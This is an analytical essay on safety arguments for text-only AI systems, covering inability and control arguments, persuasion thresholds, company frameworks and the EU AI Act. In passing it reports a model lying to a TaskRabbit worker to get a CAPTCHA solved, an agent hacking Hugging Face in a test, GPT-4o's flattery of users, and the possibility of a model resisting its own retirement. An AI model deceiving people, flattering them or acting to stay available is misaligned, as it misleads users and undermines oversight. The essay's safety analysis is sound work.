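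No comparable figures exist for GPT-4o's ordinary users, who seldom report whether they took its advice. OpenAI can also be treated as a reader, since it drew conclusions from how people responded to the model's replies. It followed users' preference for those replies when it released the April update and when it restored GPT-4o in August, but overrode that preference when it withdrew the update and when it retired the model in February 2026. Four decisions are too few for a meaningful rate, but they show that OpenAI could act against what users preferred.

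### Does the output serve a consistent end?

If a system has a goal of its own, its output should change with the circumstances in whatever way still achieves that goal. A person who wants to reach a village will walk around a dam in the way, or come back with a ladder, while water running downhill towards the village stops at the dam. A constant bias isn't enough to show that a system has a goal, because a scale that always reads low is biased without having one.

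ChatGPT's answers about the grants don't look like this. If it had been aiming at cancellations, it is hard to see why it would have answered "No" about 400 times. Those answers also count somewhat against McMahon's suggestion that it was trying to satisfy officials who wanted reasons to cancel. For her explanation to be right, the model must have inferred what Fox wanted from his repeated requests, so it needed access to the earlier ones. It is unclear whether Fox put the descriptions into one long conversation or started a new one each time.

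Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating Fox's question with an added sentence saying that the user hopes to save as many grants as possible, and again with one saying that he hopes to cancel them. If the model answers "Yes" less often to the first user and more often to the second, it is adapting its answers to serve the user's ends. If the answers hardly change, the broad wording of the question is probably enough to explain them. The results would suggest that the model had some end of its own only if its answers leaned the same way whatever the user wanted and however the researchers changed the question.

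The April version of GPT-4o comes closer to meeting this test. It pushed towards users' approval in conversations on many subjects, and that end came from its training, not from users' requests. It is unclear how flexible it was. If it became blunt with people who disliked flattery, it was pursuing approval in a fairly strong sense, but if it flattered them too, it only had a habit that usually earned approval. Neither would be strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, because a model can seek a user's approval without any idea of what a company might do as a result.

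It would be more worrying if GPT-4o had worked to stay available. The model could have known about its retirement only if a user mentioned it or a web search turned it up. A researcher could compare conversations in which users told GPT-4o that OpenAI was about to retire it with conversations in which they said the same about another model. If GPT-4o urged users to protest only its own retirement, that would be real evidence that it aimed to stay available. Users have shared some of their farewell conversations, but they chose which ones, and only OpenAI could draw a representative sample.

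## What this means for safety arguments based on limited capabilities

A company that argues an AI system is safe to release usually claims that the system lacks some ability, or some means of acting, that a disaster would require. It rarely tries to measure the system's power. This kind of argument is less reliable for text-only systems than it seems. They can't run code, move money or open a bridge themselves, but these limits are a poor guide to what people will do after reading their output.

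### Inability arguments and the settings they assume

In aerospace, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers write a safety case before people use a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI and describes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, and a control argument is that it couldn't do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers who judge that another system is safe.

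An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of people who try to think of every way the system could cause a catastrophe. They design "proxy tasks", which are safe to run and which any system able to cause the catastrophe should be able to do. For a biological weapon, the task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions about weapon development. The developer then has to show that the system fails the tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations, and that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed. The system must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The red team must be about as inventive as the people who will try to misuse the system. Since nobody can be sure of that, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. The argument is stronger if the system fails even much easier versions of the tasks than if it only just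 fails the original ones.

They rated such arguments as practical and potentially strong but expected them to stop working as AI improved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made the same prediction. Baum (2024) made an argument of this kind in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. He listed six abilities that an AI system might need to take over the world, including hacking, strategic planning and manipulating people. His simple model of the risk multiplies the probability that a system with a given set of abilities could take over by the probability that its goals would make the takeover a catastrophe. He concluded that the language models of the time fell well short of the abilities needed. Two years later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws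 in many well-protected systems, so a safety argument for that model can no longer rely on an inability to hack.

Strictly speaking, "it only writes text" and "it has no tools" are control arguments, not inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if someone puts the system on an unmonitored server with a great deal of computing power. A model lacks tools because of how an operator set it up, and the operator can change that in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues call this type of control "isolation", meaning that a system can affect the world only through a few well-monitored channels. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that is incapable however people modify or use it from one that is capable but restricted.

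The distinction matters because a control argument depends on an accurate description of the setting, and developers sometimes omit most of that description. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure but couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Gmail and Android. The wider deployment would let the model affect far more decisions without changing its test scores.

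### "It only writes, so little can happen"

The simplest safety argument for a text-only system has three premises:

1. The system does nothing except write text.
2. A system that only writes text can bring about few different states of the world.
3. A system that can bring about few states can do little harm.

The system produces only text, but whether it can bring about just a few states depends on what the modeler counts as a state.

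The argument fails at its last premise, even when the number of states is small, because having few possible outcomes doesn't limit how bad the worst one can be. The engineer's bridge either opens or stays closed, and if it is about to collapse, one of those outcomes could kill people. The infant who died in Penda's trial needed oxygen, and a clinician either gives oxygen or doesn't.

A better version of the argument would claim that no outcome the system can influence is very bad. That works for the system that orders an office's tea and coffee, and it would work equally well with a thousand drinks to choose from, because the system's safety doesn't depend on the number of outcomes.

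Still, a small set of outputs rules some things out. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't write a persuasive speech, a working computer virus or instructions for making a poison in one reply. Someone could extract a 100-token recipe from it one bit at a time, but that would take about 1,661 well-chosen questions. An operator could probably prevent this by limiting the number of questions or watching for strange sequences of them.

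Researchers studied this protection before modern chatbots existed. They used the word "oracle" for a hypothetical AI that only answers questions, and Baum mentions work from 2012 and 2018 on whether such a system could take over anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed limiting how much information an oracle's answers could carry. This is a sensible defense against a system that plans to manipulate its questioners and must convey more information to do so. It does much less to prevent ordinary mistakes, since a wrong "yes" to a question about a bridge takes only one bit.

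### "It scored below the threshold, so its influence is small"

A more sophisticated argument starts from tests on people:

1. In tests, the model's effect on people's opinions or behavior was below a chosen threshold.
2. A model that scores below the threshold has only a small effect on each reader.
3. If a system's effect on each reader is small, its total influence is small.

This argument comes closest of the three to a true inability argument. The threshold test is a proxy task, and failing it is supposed to show that the model couldn't persuade people on a large scale.

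The easiest step to refute is the assumption that a sum of small effects must be small. Suppose the threshold is a shift of 5 percentage points in what people do. A model that shifts 1,000 readers by 10 points is over the threshold and changes 100 decisions. A model that shifts 100 million readers by 0.1 points is far below it but changes 100,000 decisions, which don't cancel out because they all shift in the same direction.

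The other weak point is the assumption that a test score describes a model's effect on readers in general. Persuasion tests usually measure how a model's arguments affect strangers. Penda's system influenced treatment much more after its first month than during it, although the model stayed the same, so no single persuasion score could have predicted its influence in both periods. Fox adopted ChatGPT's "Yes" answers because they suited his purpose, and even an unpersuasive model could have written them.

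Safety arguments based on limited capabilities also depend on knowing the most a system can do, which a single test doesn't establish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, treats each one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Users may later find better prompts or connect the model to other software.

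A low persuasion score is still useful evidence if the testers tried hard to make the model persuasive, because it makes it less likely that someone who buys access could change a great many people's minds about an unfamiliar subject with one conversation each. But a developer might find it hard to get a low score honestly. All seven recent models that Chen and colleagues tested were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, so a threshold that these models pass has to allow more influence per person reached than a normal campaign has.

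### "It has no tools, so it can't act"

The third argument is about permissions:

1. The system has no tools, accounts or devices of its own.
2. Nothing harmful happens unless a person acts on what the system wrote.
3. People will notice harmful advice and decline to act on it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accepts a similar argument as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers don't want. Among the claims a developer could make about such a model, it lists "System Architecture", the claim that the model can't take harmful actions because it lacks the necessary output channels or can't persist long enough.

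The grant review casts doubt on the premise about people. Fox adopted the "Yes" answers wholesale, and McDonald didn't know that a machine had written the explanations. Penda's clinicians left many warnings unresolved, but those warnings were mostly good, so this doesn't show that the clinicians would have caught bad ones.

A system can also get a person to do what it can't. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a test in early 2023 in which an AI model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The model persuaded a worker from the service Taskrabbit to solve it by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. The model had access to an online service, so it wasn't text-only in the strict sense used here, but it needed only one false sentence to get around its lack of sight.

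The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case looked for disasters that had needed neither secrecy nor unusual skill, and found two. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, which is less than the $1 billion the reviewers used as a minimum for severe harm. In each case the ordinary checks failed to stop one bad change. If a programmer had copied the faulty code from a chatbot's reply, the chatbot would have needed no permissions of its own, because the programmer already had them.

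The absence of tools still has substantial benefits, as the same example shows. Knight Capital's software sent nearly 1,500 orders a second. A system whose every suggestion needs a person's approval can't do that, because no one can approve orders that fast. It also can't break into a computer, copy itself elsewhere or keep working after the conversation ends unless someone helps it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in 2026 one of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A model that could only write to a person couldn't have done this by itself.

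All of this protection disappears if software reads the text and acts on it. For example, if a clinic set its record system to cancel any prescription that gets a red alert, the model would write the same words as before, but the clinic would have given it a tool for canceling prescriptions. A safety argument based on the model's lack of tools therefore has to cover what the reader's software does with the text, and it has to expire when that changes.

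### How companies and the EU treat influence through text

OpenAI's safety framework once had a threshold for persuasion. A model would be rated "Critical", the highest level, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. On April 15, 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and kept three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

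In a brief explanation, OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, under which "severe" harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigate influence operations.

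Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

The decision is easier to defend by OpenAI's own criteria than its critics allow, because a conversation about tuition fees doesn't kill thousands of people and most of its effect on opinions fades within months. But those criteria were designed for sudden disasters, so they are a weak basis for deciding what to track. Harm spread over millions of decisions doesn't happen at a single moment, and the results of a vote or an operation can last long after the opinion behind it has faded.

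Nine days after removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI began releasing the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It would be unfair to blame the removal, because even under the earlier rules a flattering chatbot would hardly have reached a level at which it could convince almost anyone of almost anything. The framework covers updates that might push a model over a capability threshold. Rules of this kind can easily miss an update like this one, which made the model's manner worse without obviously making it more capable.

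OpenAI may soon change its framework. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible skill at hacking. Neither has much to do with influence through text. On September 1 the company was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to the April 2025 version. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to CNA, human agency is now one of the Spec's five main values, and models should help users make their own decisions. This is relevant to persuasion, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

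Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework on September 22, 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory and described a study of manipulation. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steered them, with or without explicit instructions to do so. They then measured attitudes and behavior, looking separately at how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it.

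That separation is an improvement over a single score, because a model that is good at manipulating people when told to may rarely do it otherwise. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026, still the newest version in July 2026), places harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking. That category fits a propagandist using a chatbot, but it fits less well when no one intends the effect, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or when the model's answers merely suit an official who has already made up his mind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

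The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice brings harmful manipulation back as a risk for companies that had dropped it. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must assess harmful manipulation among other risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and a Californian law. The framework has three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

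Monitoring is useful because Penda couldn't have learned before launch how its clinicians would respond two months later. But its usefulness depends on what OpenAI looks for. The document defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. Monitoring for strategic campaigns would probably miss a shared mistake in medical advice. The document's examples of serious risk also include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident", which doesn't cover a slight shift in a hundred thousand separate decisions.

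The AI Act takes some account of reach. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra duties. As adopted in 2024, the list includes the number of registered end users. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

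Counting users measures something that capability thresholds ignore, because two equally capable models can have very different numbers of users. But the count shows little about what those users decide, since it treats a teenager asking for homework help the same as an official reviewing grants. DOGE's review of more than a thousand grants would have added two officials to the count, and the clinicians with AI Consult in Penda's main analysis would have added 57 people.

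### Two hundred decisions or a hundred thousand

Suppose a clinical system comments on 10,000 decisions a week and changes 2% of them, or 200. In the same week, a public chatbot answers 100 million questions and changes what people do in 0.1% of cases, or 100,000. The clinical system is 20 times as likely to change a given decision, but the chatbot changes 500 times as many decisions.

Neither number measures harm. Many of the changes will be improvements, as most seem to have been in Nairobi, and a changed prescription usually matters more than a changed choice of restaurant. If all the changes were for the worse, the clinical system would do more total harm only if its average mistake were more than 500 times as serious as the other system's. It might be, since some of its mistakes could kill a patient.

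The table continues the example with invented rates of harm:

| | Clinical system | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions or questions a week | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share changed | 2% | 0.1% |
| Changed decisions | 200 | 100,000 |
| Changed decisions that lead to serious harm | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Serious harms | 4 | 2 |
| Share that nobody can undo | three-quarters | half |
| Serious harms that nobody can undo | 3 | 1 |

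On these assumptions, the clinical system is more dangerous than the chatbot, even though it changes far fewer decisions. If serious harm followed one in 5,000 of the chatbot's changes instead of one in 50,000, the chatbot would cause 20 serious harms and be the more dangerous system. The invented rows matter as much as the ones an operator could count, and they are much harder to estimate.

Even the share of changed decisions is hard to measure when it is small. Suppose half of people would make a certain choice without the system's advice, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift with the usual 5% significance test. To detect a shift of 2 percentage points, she needs about 9,800 decisions in each of two groups. The clinics would supply that many in roughly two weeks, although she would need more if each clinician made many similar decisions. To detect a shift of 0.1 points,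 she needs about 3.9 million decisions in each group. No university has as many users as the chatbot's operator, so outsiders would find it very hard to detect the chatbot's effect without the operator's help, even though that effect produces the larger total.

### A repaired argument

A company can still argue that a text-only system is safe enough. But the argument has to describe the people who read the answers as carefully as it describes the model. One version is:

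1. We know who reads the system's answers and which decisions they use them for.
2. No reader can cause more than a stated amount of harm by acting on a bad answer.
3. Readers reject most of the bad answers that matter.
4. The system's mistakes don't all fall on the same kind of case at the same time, or someone would notice quickly if they did.
5. People can detect and reverse most wrong decisions before they do serious damage.
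6. The system is therefore unlikely to cause more than a stated amount of harm in this setting over a stated period.

These premises resemble three questions that car engineers ask about a possible fault: how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether a driver could still control the car. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended the same questions, and they guessed that a model used across Google would need very strong evidence of safety.

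The first premise, about who reads the system's text, needs a record of use as evidence. An operator can log which staff ask questions and check a sample of decisions to see whether the answers contributed to them. The record also has to include the final reader of the text, and labeling AI-written text would help with this. At the humanities agency, the records would have needed to include McDonald, who never opened ChatGPT himself.

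An organization chart is weak evidence of what a reader of the system's output can decide, since McDonald had the final say over the grants only on paper. Tracing several past decisions and asking who could have stopped each one gives better evidence. A second signature helps only if the second person thinks independently. If two engineers each miss one bad answer in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one bad answer in a hundred will get past both. If the second engineer just asks the same chatbot, close to one in ten could get past both.

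An operator can estimate the override rate by planting bad answers and counting how many readers reject, but it needs a large sample. Even if clinicians reject all 100 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In a hospital, the testers would have to use simulated patients or step in before anyone acted on a planted error, and clinicians who expect a test may be unusually alert. The operator should repeat the test, since readers who have seen a thousand good answers may check the next one less carefully.

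To find shared errors, testers have to sort mistakes by type as well as count them. They might ask the same medical question about infants, pregnant women and people with kidney disease, and see whether the errors cluster. They should repeat this whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions. Releasing a new version to a small group first would limit the damage and let the operator compare it with the current version.

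The evidence for **reversibility** is the time it takes to notice a wrong decision, correct it and repair the consequences. OpenAI quickly replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with the earlier one, but this did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the flattering version's advice. If an infant dies for lack of oxygen, the time it takes to fix the software is irrelevant. Operators could introduce a harmless error as a drill and time how long the organization takes to find and undo it.

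A calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose the clinical system makes 10,000 decisions a week and gives seriously wrong advice in 3% of them, or 300. If clinicians accept a tenth of that advice, they make 30 wrong decisions. Follow-up visits catch 80% of these in time, so about 6 do lasting damage each week.

Now suppose that 500 of the week's decisions concern infants' doses, and that an update makes the advice on them wrong every time. The advice looks reasonable, so clinicians accept 40% of it and make 200 wrong decisions. If follow-up visits again catch 80% of these, the other 40 do lasting damage, on top of the usual 6 or so. An assessment that used only the average rates would have missed most of the harm. But 200 similar mistakes are easier to spot than 200 unrelated ones, if somebody collects the results from all the clinics.

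The person who writes a safety argument will usually want it to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators also review a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if later evidence undermines the safety case. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For a text-only system, these conditions should include a change of model, a new group of readers, a change that lets a reader's software act on answers automatically, and a drop in the share of bad answers that readers reject.

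This argument is much harder to make for a public chatbot, whose operator seldom learns what readers did with its answers. A company could start with the questions where mistakes are most serious, such as those about medicines, elections or suicide. For the remaining conversations, it would have little evidence about readers, override rates or reversibility, so it might have no safety argument yet, only a record of complaints and a way to withdraw the model. The model's lack of tools would still rule out a direct break-in, but it wouldn't make up for the missing evidence.
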